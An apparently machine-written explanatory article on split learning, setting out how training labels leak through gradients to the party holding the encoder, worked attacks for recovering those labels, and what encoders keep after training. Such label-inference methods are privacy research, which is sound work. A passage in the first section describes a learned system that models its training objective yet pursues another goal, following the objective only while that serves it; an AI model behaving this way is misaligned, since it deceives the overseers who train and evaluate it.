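# How training objectives reach parts of an AI system that never see the labels or the reward

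## Split training and what each part of a system sees

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers into another. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with known answers (labels), or scores its actions with a reward, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. Engineers can split the chain between different owners or machines and keep the labels on one side, and the layers on the other side will still get better at the task. What those layers contain after training matters to a company that wants to keep its labels private and to an auditor who can inspect only one model in a larger system.

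Most of the measurements come from split learning, in which organisations jointly train one network without pooling their data. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) presents several versions for hospitals. In the simplest, a radiology centre runs the first layers on its own images and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The first part is the encoder, f. The part that turns the encoder's output into a prediction is the head, h, and the two meet at the cut layer.

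### One training step

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from online advertising. A media platform shows an advertiser's ads and charges the advertiser for each user who clicks and then buys. The platform holds the viewing records, while the advertiser holds the purchase labels because the purchases happen on its own website or app. They want a model that predicts who will buy, but neither wants to hand over its records. Before training, they run a private set intersection protocol, a cryptographic procedure that finds the users they have in common, so that each row of data refers to the same person on both sides.

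The platform then picks a batch of users. For a user with viewing record X it computes f(X), a vector of d numbers, and sends the vector to the advertiser. The advertiser applies the head and gets a single number, the logit ℓ = h(f(X)), which it converts into a predicted probability of purchase:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

The next step is to compute the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. Li and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, L = log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) + (1 − y)ℓ, where y is 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. This equals −log p for a buyer and −log(1 − p) for a non-buyer, so the loss is largest when the prediction is confident and wrong.

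Now the computation runs backwards. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, giving how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little; training moves each number a small step against its slope. The chain rule of calculus supplies the slopes for early layers by multiplying together the slopes of the layers after them. At the logit the slope is simply p − y. The advertiser uses it to update the head, and also to compute the cut-layer gradient:

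g = (p − y) · ∇h(z), evaluated at z = f(X)

It sends g to the platform. The platform multiplies g by the slopes of its output with respect to its weights and uses the result to update the encoder. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same update for any number of encoders that feed one head.

Suppose the encoder's output for one user is (0.5, 1.0) and the head is ℓ = 2z₁ − z₂. The logit is then 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. If the user bought, p − y is −0.5 and the advertiser sends back the gradient (−1, 0.5). If the user did not buy, it sends (1, −0.5). Subtracting a tenth of the buyer's gradient from the output gives (0.6, 0.95), which has a logit of 0.25 and a probability of about 0.56. The platform can only make this change indirectly, by adjusting the encoder's weights. That moves the output roughly in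 the same direction and also shifts the outputs for other users with similar viewing records.

So the platform never receives y, p, the loss or the head's weights. It does receive a separate gradient for every user in the batch, and it knows which user each one belongs to. Li and colleagues point out that the advertiser cannot average or shuffle these vectors before sending them, because the platform needs each one matched to its own example to compute the update correctly. (Whether the platform can work back from g to y is a separate matter; often it can.)

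When more than one organisation contributes features about the same people, split training is a form of vertical federated learning. Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a car rental company that has many risk labels but few facts about its customers, so it brings in a bank that knows more about them. Papers in this field usually call the encoder a "bottom model" and the head a "top model".

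*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part version used for language models, in which a client keeps the first and last layers and rents a server to run the computationally demanding middle layers. The server sends its output to the client, which computes the loss locally and sends back a gradient. The middle layers therefore train without the raw text, the labels or the loss. The labels need more protection than usual because in ordinary fine-tuning they are the training text shifted by one token, so anyone who recovers them recovers the text. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) calls this arrangement "label-shielded split learning" and describes how a server can search for the label sequence that would produce the gradients it received.

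### Never observing the reward

Neither the platform's encoder nor its head takes the labels as input. The head takes in f(X) and outputs a logit, and the label enters only afterwards, in the loss formula. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of labels, usually has the same structure. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a training program that lets the model act for a number of episodes, scores the actions with a reward function, and then changes the weights so that the better actions become more likely. The score is not an input to the model. A designer could make it one, but common methods do not.

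A workable definition is that a part never observes the reward if the reward's value is never an input to its computation, in training or in use. The same definition works for labels. The reward or labels can still change the part's weights, and the labels change the encoder's weights at every training step. The definition applies to the part itself, not to its owner. The platform's engineers can store and study every gradient, but the encoder's layers do not take gradients as input. An optimiser, the program that applies the updates, uses the gradients to change the layers' weights.

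A training run also reaches different parts of a system in different ways. It affects the encoder most directly, because gradients from downstream components change the encoder's weights.

When a large model is too expensive to retrain, developers often freeze it, holding its weights fixed, and train a small set of added weights called an adapter. Gradients may pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapter, but only the adapter changes. The combined model can still behave quite differently from the original. Someone who examined only the frozen weights would find no trace of the new objective and might draw the wrong conclusion about the combined model.

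A fully frozen part has no adapter, and the parts trained around it must work with its outputs as they are. A tool that a model calls through text, such as a search engine or another company's model, is further removed from training. The model writes a query and the tool returns an answer, usually with no gradient passing between them. But the query can state the objective directly ("list the users most likely to buy"), so a tool that the training never changes can receive the objective as an input, which the trained encoder never does.

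These four positions are relative to a single training run. An image model that is frozen in one run may have been trained years earlier on other labels, and those may closely resemble the new ones.

### Labels, rules and goals

"Information about the objective" can mean the label of a particular training example, the general rule that links inputs to labels, or a disposition to pursue the objective. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

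In the advertising case, an example's label records, for instance, whether user 4,071 bought the bicycle. Li and colleagues test whether such labels leak to an adversarial platform that follows the training procedure honestly but tries to guess the label of every training example from the gradient it received.

The rule describes which viewing records tend to go with purchases. Someone who knows the rule may still not know a user's label because, as Li and colleagues observe, interested users buy only some of the time, depending on money and time. Even the best possible rule therefore gives only a probability that user 4,071 made a purchase. Stolen labels do not themselves provide the rule, but Fu and colleagues note that a thief could use them to train a predictor.

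Fu and colleagues test whether an encoder has learned the labelling rule by checking whether it helps to label examples not used in training. In one experiment, they cut small photographs from ten classes in half and gave one half to each of two participants, only one of whom had labels. After joint training, the participant without labels added new layers to its encoder and trained the resulting model on 40 labelled images and its unlabelled ones. The completed model correctly classified 63% of unseen test images from half of each picture, compared with 17% for the same design with an untrained encoder. Some of that gap may reflect a general ability to process images rather than anything specific to the ten classes, so the result shows that the encoder helps with labelling but not how much of the rule it learned from the labels.

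A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal vectors, without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error rate fell almost without interruption through the network, reaching 31% for a probe on the last block of layers.

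It is tempting to conclude that deeper layers contain more information about the label. In the strict sense of the word they do not. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information with a yes-or-no label is at most one bit. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way of estimating mutual information. Processing X alone cannot increase its mutual information with Y, a result called the data processing inequality, I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). The encoder's output for a new user therefore cannot carry more information about that user's purchase than the viewing record did.

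Information becomes easier to extract with depth. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this by measuring only the information that a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption makes that information usable, so computation can create information on this measure. Much of what an encoder gains from training is usable information in this sense. The viewing records already contained information about purchases, and the trained encoder puts it in a form that a simple head can use.

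The inequality assumes that the label affects the encoder's output only through the input. That is true for a user outside the training set. It can fail for a user inside it, because that user's own label helped to set the weights, so the output may contain information about the label that was not in the viewing record. Memorising labels is therefore mathematically distinct from learning a rule.

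Liu, Xu and colleagues estimate each layer's mutual information with the label, find that it mostly increases with depth, and offer a proof that it must. The proof treats the label as the last link in a chain that runs from the input through every layer, and so assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the label that the previous layer held. Within a single encoder, that assumption and the data processing inequality together imply that the information stays constant across layers. The head can hold more information than any one encoder when it combines features from several parties. But a rise inside one party's encoder, on data outside the training set, more plausibly reflects how much information their estimator could detect. Liu, Xu and colleagues may still be right that encoders do most of the feature extraction and heads most of the mapping to labels, but that is a claim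 about usable information rather than mutual information.

A probe can also succeed by finding information that the rest of the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that a layer can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Even a system that represents its training objective may not be disposed to pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers trained systems that search for ways to achieve some goal, and distinguishes two ways the training objective could enter such a system. In internalisation, the system's own goal moves towards the training objective until the two agree robustly. In modelling, the objective becomes part of the system's model of the world, and its goal may remain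 something else. Such a system could represent the scoring rule perfectly but follow it only while doing so served another goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that rewards and losses change a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Both works rely on conceptual arguments and worked examples, not experiments, but the essay does specify what would count as evidence. It calls an agent a reward optimiser if the agent reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

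Split-learning studies do not include a test of choices. They directly measure how well labels and the general rule can be recovered, but they do not measure dispositions. The platform's encoder maps a viewing record to a vector and has no options to choose between. Even if a probe could read "likely to buy" from that vector without error, the same encoder could be used in a system that promotes purchases or one that blocks suspicious ones.

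## What one gradient reveals about a label

The media platform in the advertising example receives one vector for each user in a batch, g = (p − y) · ∇h(z). The factor p − y is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. The term log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) has slope −e^(−ℓ) / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), which equals −(1 − p), and the term (1 − y)ℓ has slope 1 − y, so their sum is p − y. The other factor, ∇h(z), is the head gradient, which lists how fast the logit changes with each number in the encoder's output. It is computed from that output and the head's current weights, without using y.

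The label therefore affects g only through p − y. The predicted probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so this factor is negative for every buyer and positive for every non-buyer. Its size is 1 − p for a buyer and p for a non-buyer.

Suppose the advertiser uses the earlier head, ℓ = 2z₁ − z₂, whose gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, and predicts p = 0.1 for some user. If the user bought, the factor is −0.9 and the platform receives (−1.8, 0.9). If not, the factor is +0.1 and the platform receives (0.2, −0.1). The two vectors point in opposite directions, as they would at any p. The buyer's vector is nine times as long here, but the lengths are equal at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.9 the non-buyer's vector is longer.

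The platform sees neither p nor the head gradient, so it cannot read off the sign directly. A non-buyer with p = 0.9 would also produce the vector (−1.8, 0.9) if the head were ℓ = −2z₁ + z₂. Every label inference method has to resolve this ambiguity, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume the attacker knows.

An attacker who knows the head's weights can easily recover the label. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) studies a system in which a server runs the encoder while each user's device runs the head and keeps the label and some private features. The attacking server, which knows the head's weights, tries every combination of label and private features, computes the gradient that each would produce, and keeps the one that best matches the gradient it received. It recovered the labels perfectly on three datasets, covering incomes,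 bank marketing and clicks on adverts. In one test the server had to guess seven private features as well as the label. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell to 0.25 for race and 0.32 for education but stayed at 1 for the label, probably because a wrong label reverses the predicted gradient, while a wrong guess about education changes it only somewhat.

### Length and direction

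Li and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who knows how the gradients of positive and negative examples tend to differ but not the head or the predictions. The attacker turns each gradient into a single score and guesses "positive" above some threshold. They measure the attacker's success by leak AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If two buyers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-buyers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the buyer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the leak AUC is 0.83. A leak AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the classes perfectly, although the attacker still has to find it.

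One of Li and colleagues' scores is the length, or norm, of the gradient. It works if two conditions hold. First, the model's predictions must usually be further from the true label on positive examples than on negative ones, so that 1 − p for a buyer tends to exceed p for a non-buyer. Second, head gradients must have similar lengths in both classes, or their variation would hide this difference. Li and colleagues expect the first condition to hold in advertising and disease prediction, where many negatives but few positives are obvious.

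Rare positives make this more likely, but Li and colleagues show with a toy example that it can also happen when the classes are equally common. Adapted to shoppers, their example has 100 buyers and 100 non-buyers. The viewing records of all the buyers and 10 of the non-buyers show interest, and those of the other 90 non-buyers show none. The best possible predictor gives interested users p = 10/11 and everyone else p = 0. The factor p − y then has size 1/11 for buyers, 0 for the 90 uninterested users and 10/11 for the 10 interested non-buyers. If head gradients are equally long, the norm score ranks each buyer above 90 of the 100 non-buyers, for a leak AUC of 0.9. Ranking users by the predictor's own output would give a slightly higher AUC of 0.95, so a high leak AUC does not prove that the gradient added anything to the viewing record. In this example, though, the gradient and the viewing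 record together would identify every buyer, because among interested users only buyers have short gradients.

The other score uses direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For two users a and b,

cos(g_a, g_b) = sign(p_a − y_a) · sign(p_b − y_b) · cos(∇h_a, ∇h_b)

The product of the two signs is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If the two head gradients always form an acute angle, the last term is positive, and the similarity of two gradients shows whether the two users have the same label. To tell which group is which, the platform only needs to know which class is rarer. It can call a user a non-buyer if more than half of the other gradients point in the same general direction as that user's gradient.

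The acute angles are better understood as a regularity that Li and colleagues observed in their trained models than as a guarantee. They attribute the angles to common activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, whose slopes are never negative. That explanation is incomplete, because head gradients also depend on the head's weights, which can be negative. For example, a head can compute |z| from two standard units, and its gradient is then +1 when z is above zero and −1 when z is below. Two buyers on opposite sides of zero would produce opposite gradients.

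On Criteo, a public dataset of online advertising records, the norm score had a leak AUC above 0.9 and the cosine score had one of 1 at five checkpoints in the first 500 training steps. For the cosine score, the attacker had the gradient of one known positive example in each batch, which is more information than the majority count requires.

On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images used to predict melanoma, both scores stayed near 1 throughout training. Fewer than 2% of the original images were positive, and Li and colleagues discarded most of the negatives to raise the share to 10%. The network had six convolutional layers, with the cut after the fourth, so each gradient contained 1,600 numbers.

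The leak persisted when the gradients came from the encoder's first layer instead of the cut layer. It can persist because p − y is a single number that scales the whole vector, and it remains a factor however many layers' slopes the chain rule multiplies in. Those slopes could in principle make it harder to detect. Unless the advertiser adds noise to the gradients, every layer of the encoder trains on signals that contain this factor.

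### Systems without a trained head

In some vertical federated systems, each participant's model outputs one score per class, and a server with no trainable head adds up the scores and converts the totals into probabilities. The gradient for each class score is then the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. If the predictions for three classes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third is correct, every participant receives (0.2, 0.5, −0.7) and can identify the label from the only negative entry.

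Fu and colleagues used this sign method on six datasets, including one with 100 classes, and recovered every training label. Neither the derivation nor the 100-class result supports a later claim by Liu, Xu and colleagues that sign methods are generally restricted to two classes. The method is limited to training examples, though, because the server sends no gradients when the finished system makes predictions.

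An obvious precaution is to hide the individual gradients and give each participant only an average over the batch. Systems can do this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that averaging is often not enough when there is no trained head. The participant sees the average gradient of its last layer's weights, which combines the hidden per-example gradients with the features that entered that layer. It computed those features itself, so it can write

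Q = U · A

Q is the averaged gradient, A contains the participant's own features, and U contains the unknown per-example gradients, scaled by the averaging constant. The linear equations relating them have a single solution for U when the batch is no larger than the rank of A, the number of independent directions in the features.

Suppose a batch has two examples, with features (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the averaged gradient for the class "cat" is (−0.15, 0.2). Doubling it undoes the averaging and gives (−0.3, 0.4). Only the second example has a non-zero second feature, so its hidden gradient must be 0.4. The first entries must add up to −0.3, so the first example's hidden gradient is −0.7, and the negative sign identifies that example as the cat.

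Larger batches leave more than one solution, but the attacker can narrow them down because each example has exactly one negative entry and its entries sum to zero. The attacker also needs only the signs, so different solutions may give the same labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues searched for labels that would reproduce the observed averages. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they recovered 97.7% of labels from batches of 128 and 89.3% from batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they recovered 99.9% and 92.2%.

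### Many classes behind a trained head

A trained head makes the problem harder when there are more than two classes. If the head is a single layer with weight matrix W, the cut-layer gradient is

g = Wᵀ(p − y)

where p and y now have one entry per class. The vector p − y still has exactly one negative entry, but W mixes the entries together, and the attacker does not know W.

Liu and Lyu (2022) argue in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* that gradients from the same class should still resemble each other. The argument is strong early in training. If a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, two examples of the same class have identical vectors p − y, while two examples of different classes have a cosine similarity of about −0.11. Later, the remaining large gradients come from mistakes, and the pattern weakens. If the model confidently calls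 a cat a dog, the vector for that example has a similarity of 0.5 with the vector for a cat mistaken for a deer, and the same similarity with the vector for a bird mistaken for a dog. The weights W can distort these angles further.

One method scales all gradients to the same length and sorts them into as many groups as there are classes, starting from one labelled example of each class. With the network cut at the last layer, the method recovered all training labels on six datasets. With the cut just after the first layer, accuracy was 99.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100.

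In March 2026 Liu, Xu and colleagues reported the opposite. Clustering gradients gave very low accuracy, sometimes below chance, even on MNIST with only one party lacking labels. Attacking early in training rather than after it made little difference, so the growing role of mistakes cannot fully explain the failure. The sign method still worked in their tests. They give no figures for the clustering test, so it is hard to reconcile with Liu and Lyu's near-perfect MNIST result. A difference in how the two teams initialized the clusters or assigned labels to them could matter, since even perfectly sorted examples score below chance if most clusters get the wrong labels. For now, gradient clustering is unreliable, despite Liu and Lyu's very good results.

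Its failure would not show that the labels are absent from the gradients, because a different method has recovered them. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, have the attacker replay the training. The attacker saves each encoder output along with the gradient that came back for it, builds a substitute head, and gives every example a made-up label. It then adjusts the substitute head and the labels together to minimise

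E‖g − g′‖ + λ₁ · E[H(y′, p′)] / H(P) + λ₂ · KL(P ‖ P′)

The first term is the average distance between the real gradients g and the gradients g′ that the substitutes produce. In the second, H(y′, p′) is the cross-entropy between a made-up label y′ and the substitute head's prediction p′. It is small when each label puts nearly all its probability on one class and the head predicts that class. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the class proportions, makes the term comparable across datasets. The third measures how far the made-up labels' class proportions, P′, are from the true proportions, P. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. The attacker tries up to 500 settings of these constants and the learning rates. It has no true labels to check against, so it keeps the run whose gradients match best.

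After ten passes through the training data, the replay method recovered 99.5% of labels on CIFAR-10, 94.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set. At that stage, the joint model correctly classified fewer than a third of CIFAR-100 test images. The gradients were therefore enough to recover the labels of individual training images well before the model had learned to classify new ones well.

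The method assumes that the attacker knows the number of classes and how common each one is. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this is realistic, since average purchase rates and disease rates are often public. The attacker can sort examples into groups without any labelled examples, but where classes are equally common, needs about one per class to tell which group is which. The method therefore does not always meet their claim that it needs no labelled examples. The reported accuracies measure only how well the groups match the classes.

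The replay method also depends on how closely the substitute head can imitate the real one. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved the cut earlier, the real head gained convolutional layers that the substitute lacked, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.4% to 65.7%. After only one pass through the data, it was 30.7%, because the real head was still changing quickly while the attacker tried to fit all its gradients with one fixed substitute. An attacker could try several substitute designs and keep the best match.

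A low score from one attack is weak evidence that a gradient is safe to share, because small differences in method can decide whether an attack of this kind works at all. UnSplit, an earlier attack that only matches gradients, reached 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, barely above chance. They credit their own method's success to the two extra terms in the formula, but it still recovered 99.8% of CIFAR-10 labels without them, so its advantage on that dataset probably came from the search over settings. The terms mattered far more on CIFAR-100, where removing them cut accuracy to 20%.

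### Continuous labels

Labels can also be quantities, such as house prices. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the head gradient. An attacker who knows neither cannot tell a large error with a small head gradient from a small error with a large one, and needs some known labels to determine the scale. *Defending Label Inference Attacks in Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) describes gradient matching as the main method for such tasks. Methods that start from the trained encoder are used to support it, because on their own they need many known labels.

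Xie, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting*, tested a replay method on house prices in Boston and California and on the output of a power plant. With 4 to 40 known labels, the method had average errors of 3.5% to 5.4%. An attacker who trained a substitute head on the known labels alone had errors of 68% to 89%.

That comparison makes the attack look stronger than it is. The power plant's output ranged only from about 420 to 496, so someone who always guessed the midpoint would never be wrong by more than 9%. The method's 5.4% error is a modest improvement on that, and the comparison attack's 68% error is far worse.

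The experiments also used absolute error as the loss, whose slope is +1 or −1 however large the error is. A gradient then shows at most whether the prediction was too high or too low. Apart from its sign, this gradient equals the head gradient, which should help an attacker reconstruct the head and hence its predictions. The results fit this account, since the inferred labels for Boston prices were off by 2.31 on average and the model's own predictions were off by 2.24 on test data. The two errors were also close on the other datasets. Xie and colleagues probably recovered something near the model's predictions, which are good estimates of the labels only when the model is accurate.

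### How much the head protects

The attacker's uncertainty about the head provides much of a label's protection. If there is no trained head, or the attacker knows its weights, individual gradients reveal class labels almost completely, and averaging over a batch hides them only partly. With two classes, an ordinary trained head hides little more than a sign. The attacker can determine that sign from one known positive example, or from knowing which class is rarer, provided that the head gradients point in broadly similar directions.

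Label recovery is much less certain when there are many classes and the head is deep, unfamiliar or still changing quickly. The best attacks then recover from about a third of the labels to nearly all of them, and some attacks recover almost none. Continuous labels can be even harder to recover, because with an absolute-error loss a single gradient does not contain the size of the prediction error.

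All these methods need a gradient for the example being examined. The platform can use them to learn whether a past user bought the bicycle, but it has no gradient for a new user. It can infer that user's label only from the viewing record and what the encoder learned in training.

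## What the encoder keeps after training

The platform can delete each gradient once it has updated its encoder, but the update stays in the weights. A linear model is simple enough to show what those updates contain. Suppose the encoder multiplies a viewing record x by a matrix of weights W, so that its output is z = Wx, and the head computes the logit ℓ = v · z from a vector v. The cut-layer gradient is then (p − y)v, and one training step of size η changes the encoder's weights to

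W − η(p − y) v xᵀ

Here v xᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ times xⱼ. For a different user, with record x′, the encoder's output changes by

Δz′ = −η(p − y)(x · x′) v

The dot product x · x′ is large when two records have a lot in common. A training step on one user therefore also moves the outputs for similar users along v, forwards if the first user bought and backwards if not.

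Suppose the records count visits to pages about bicycles, helmets and gardening. A user with record (1, 1, 0) buys the bicycle after the model gave a probability of 0.5. With the earlier head, v = (2, −1), and a step size of 0.1, one update on this purchase changes the encoder's output for a second user with record (1, 2, 0) by (0.3, −0.15). This raises the second user's logit by 0.75, even though the update did not use that user's label. The output for a third user, who visited only gardening pages, does not change.

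If the head stays fixed, all the updates in a training run add up to

W_end = W_start + v uᵀ, with u = η Σ (y − p) x

where the sum runs over every example in every step. The vector u is a weighted total of buyers' records minus a weighted total of non-buyers' records. It has one entry per type of page, so with 50 types of page and 100,000 users it cannot store everyone's label separately. What it stores is closer to the general rule, because u · x′ is high for records that resemble those of buyers.

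The encoder can still memorise an individual label in u. In the simplest case, user 4,071 is the only person who visited a page about unicycles, so that page's entry in u comes from this user alone. The entry is positive if the user bought and negative if not.

Real encoders are not linear, and their heads change during training too. A more general measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel, then takes the place of the dot product. It describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, work it out for a small network with encoder weights w and a single head weight a. The effect on the logit is proportional to

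η_w a² (x · x′) + η_a (w · x)(w · x′)

where η_w and η_a are the two parts' learning rates. The first term comes from the change in the encoder and the second from the change in the head. A large head weight makes the first term larger, because it magnifies the gradient that the encoder receives.

### How the change divides between encoder and head

The division is easiest to calculate in a network with only two weights, where the encoder multiplies the input by w₁ and the head multiplies the result by w₂. The loss depends only on the product w₁w₂. If L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, the chain rule gives w₁ a slope of L′w₂ and w₂ a slope of L′w₁. In gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each weight moves against its slope, so

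d(w₁²)/dt = −2L′w₁w₂ = d(w₂²)/dt

The two squares always change by the same amount, and w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training.

Suppose the data call for a product of 4. If both weights start at 0.1, the difference of squares is zero and the weights end at (2, 2). If w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at 2, the difference is −3.99 and they end near (1.57, 2.54), so the encoder's weight changes almost three times as much as the head's. Other starting points, learning rates and optimisers give other divisions:

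| Start (w₁, w₂) | Training | End (w₁, w₂) | Change in encoder | Change in head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | gradient flow | (2.00, 2.00) | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| (0.1, 2) | gradient flow | (1.57, 2.54) | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| (2, 0.1) | gradient flow | (2.54, 1.57) | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | gradient flow, encoder's learning rate four times the head's | (2.83, 1.42) | 2.73 | 1.32 |
| (0.1, 2) | simplified Adam | (1.26, 3.16) | 1.16 | 1.16 |

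All five networks make identical predictions. The task and the final accuracy therefore do not determine how much of the learning happens upstream.

The same law holds in much larger networks. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived it for linear networks of any depth. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, extended it to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. At each hidden unit, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant. Adding this up over the units at the cut layer shows that the sum of squared weights in the encoder's last layer minus the sum in the head's first layer also stays constant.

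When there is no non-linear step at the cut, Du and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a whole matrix stays constant. For the linear encoder W and head v, that matrix is WWᵀ − vvᵀ. If all the weights start near zero, WWᵀ must stay almost equal to vvᵀ, which is possible only if W is close to v uᵀ for some vector u of length one. The encoder's output is then

z = (u · x) v = (ℓ / ‖v‖²) v

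So even if the encoder outputs a hundred numbers, they are the logit multiplied by a fixed vector. The advertiser never sends the logit to the platform, but the platform could recover it from its own encoder's output, except for its scale and sign. In this idealised case, the encoder has learned the whole prediction rule, and the head adds almost nothing to it.

According to *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025), the law holds approximately when training takes small finite steps, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily pulls all weights towards zero, has a larger effect. The paper's result implies that w₁² − w₂² then shrinks exponentially, so the layers drift towards equal size whatever their initial sizes.

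The choice of optimiser can matter even more. Adam, which is widely used for large models, rescales each weight's gradient. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantity except in the two-weight case, where |w₁| − |w₂| stays constant. That is why the encoder's larger share disappears in the last row of the table. They also prove that in convolutional residual networks, whose blocks add their output to their input, no such conservation law links the neighbouring layers of two successive blocks. If the cut falls between blocks, the law does not constrain how learning divides across it.

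The law also describes only the sizes of the weights, and an encoder's weights can change a lot without its features changing much. Kunin and colleagues call a small encoder with a large head an "upstream" start. In a linear network, a strongly upstream start moves the encoder's weights but hardly changes which inputs the network treats as similar. In a ReLU network, moving the encoder's weights also changes which units respond to which inputs, so the same start can speed up the learning of new features. They trained ReLU networks on data generated by a smaller "teacher" network. The encoder's weights lined up closely with the teacher's after an upstream start with small weights, but did not line up at all when the imbalance was reversed. The initial sizes of the two parts can therefore affect what a realistic encoder learns, though the two-weight formula cannot predict how much.

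### Adding a new head

Theory leaves it uncertain how much the encoder keeps, so researchers have measured it. In the main method, model completion, they add new layers to a trained encoder and train the combined model with a few labels. Fu and colleagues used this method on the halved photographs. For most datasets they trained with MixMatch, an algorithm that makes the model's own predictions on unlabelled examples more confident and uses them as provisional labels. It also blends pairs of examples and their labels to make extra training data.

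One dataset contains small images of breast tissue, labelled by whether they show a common type of cancer. With 70 labelled images, the completed model reached an F1 score of 0.7614 on about 69,000 training images and 0.7519 on unseen ones. The full joint model, which also had the other participant's images and was trained on every label, scored 0.8340. If 28% of the images are positive, as in the complete collection, answering "cancer" every time would score about 0.44.

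The results on all six datasets, as percentages, were:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Completed model, training data | Completed model, test data | Joint model, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 40 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, top five guesses) | 400 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 40 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 73.7 |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | 100 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
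| Criteo (clicks on adverts) | 100 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Breast tissue (F1) | 70 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 83.4 |

On the last three datasets the completed model did about equally well on training and test examples, which suggests that those encoders had mostly learned a general rule. On the photographs it did 17 to 20 points better on training examples, so those encoders probably also retained information about particular labels. (The completion step itself used the unlabelled training images, which may account for some of the gap.)

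The trained encoder kept its advantage over an untrained one when Fu and colleagues varied the number of labels. With ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, one per class, accuracy on the training images was 65.5% with the trained encoder and 11.6%, barely above chance, with the untrained one. With 320 labels, the untrained encoder still reached only 32.9%. They ran this control only on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much of the 0.76 in the breast-tissue result came from joint training and how much a new model could have learned from 70 labels.

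Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of controls in *VMask*, comparing trained and random encoders for five network designs, each on three datasets. The trained encoders' average advantage ranged from 21 points for a small network on tabular data to 46 for a convolutional network on photographs, though these averages mix accuracy with other scores and are only a rough guide. On handwritten digits, the completion attack scored 79.4% with the trained encoder and 37.7% with the random one. The difference was much smaller on Criteo's advertising data, where the AUCs were 58.6% and 52.4%. The attack also became more accurate as joint training went on.

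Tan and colleagues then replaced the weights of individual layers in trained encoders with random ones before attempting completion. In a five-layer network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 54.8% after they randomised the first layer but 83.7% after they randomised the last. Later layers depend on the particular inputs that the first layer learned to produce, so randomising the first layer also makes their training useless. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that the first layer stores most of the information about labels.

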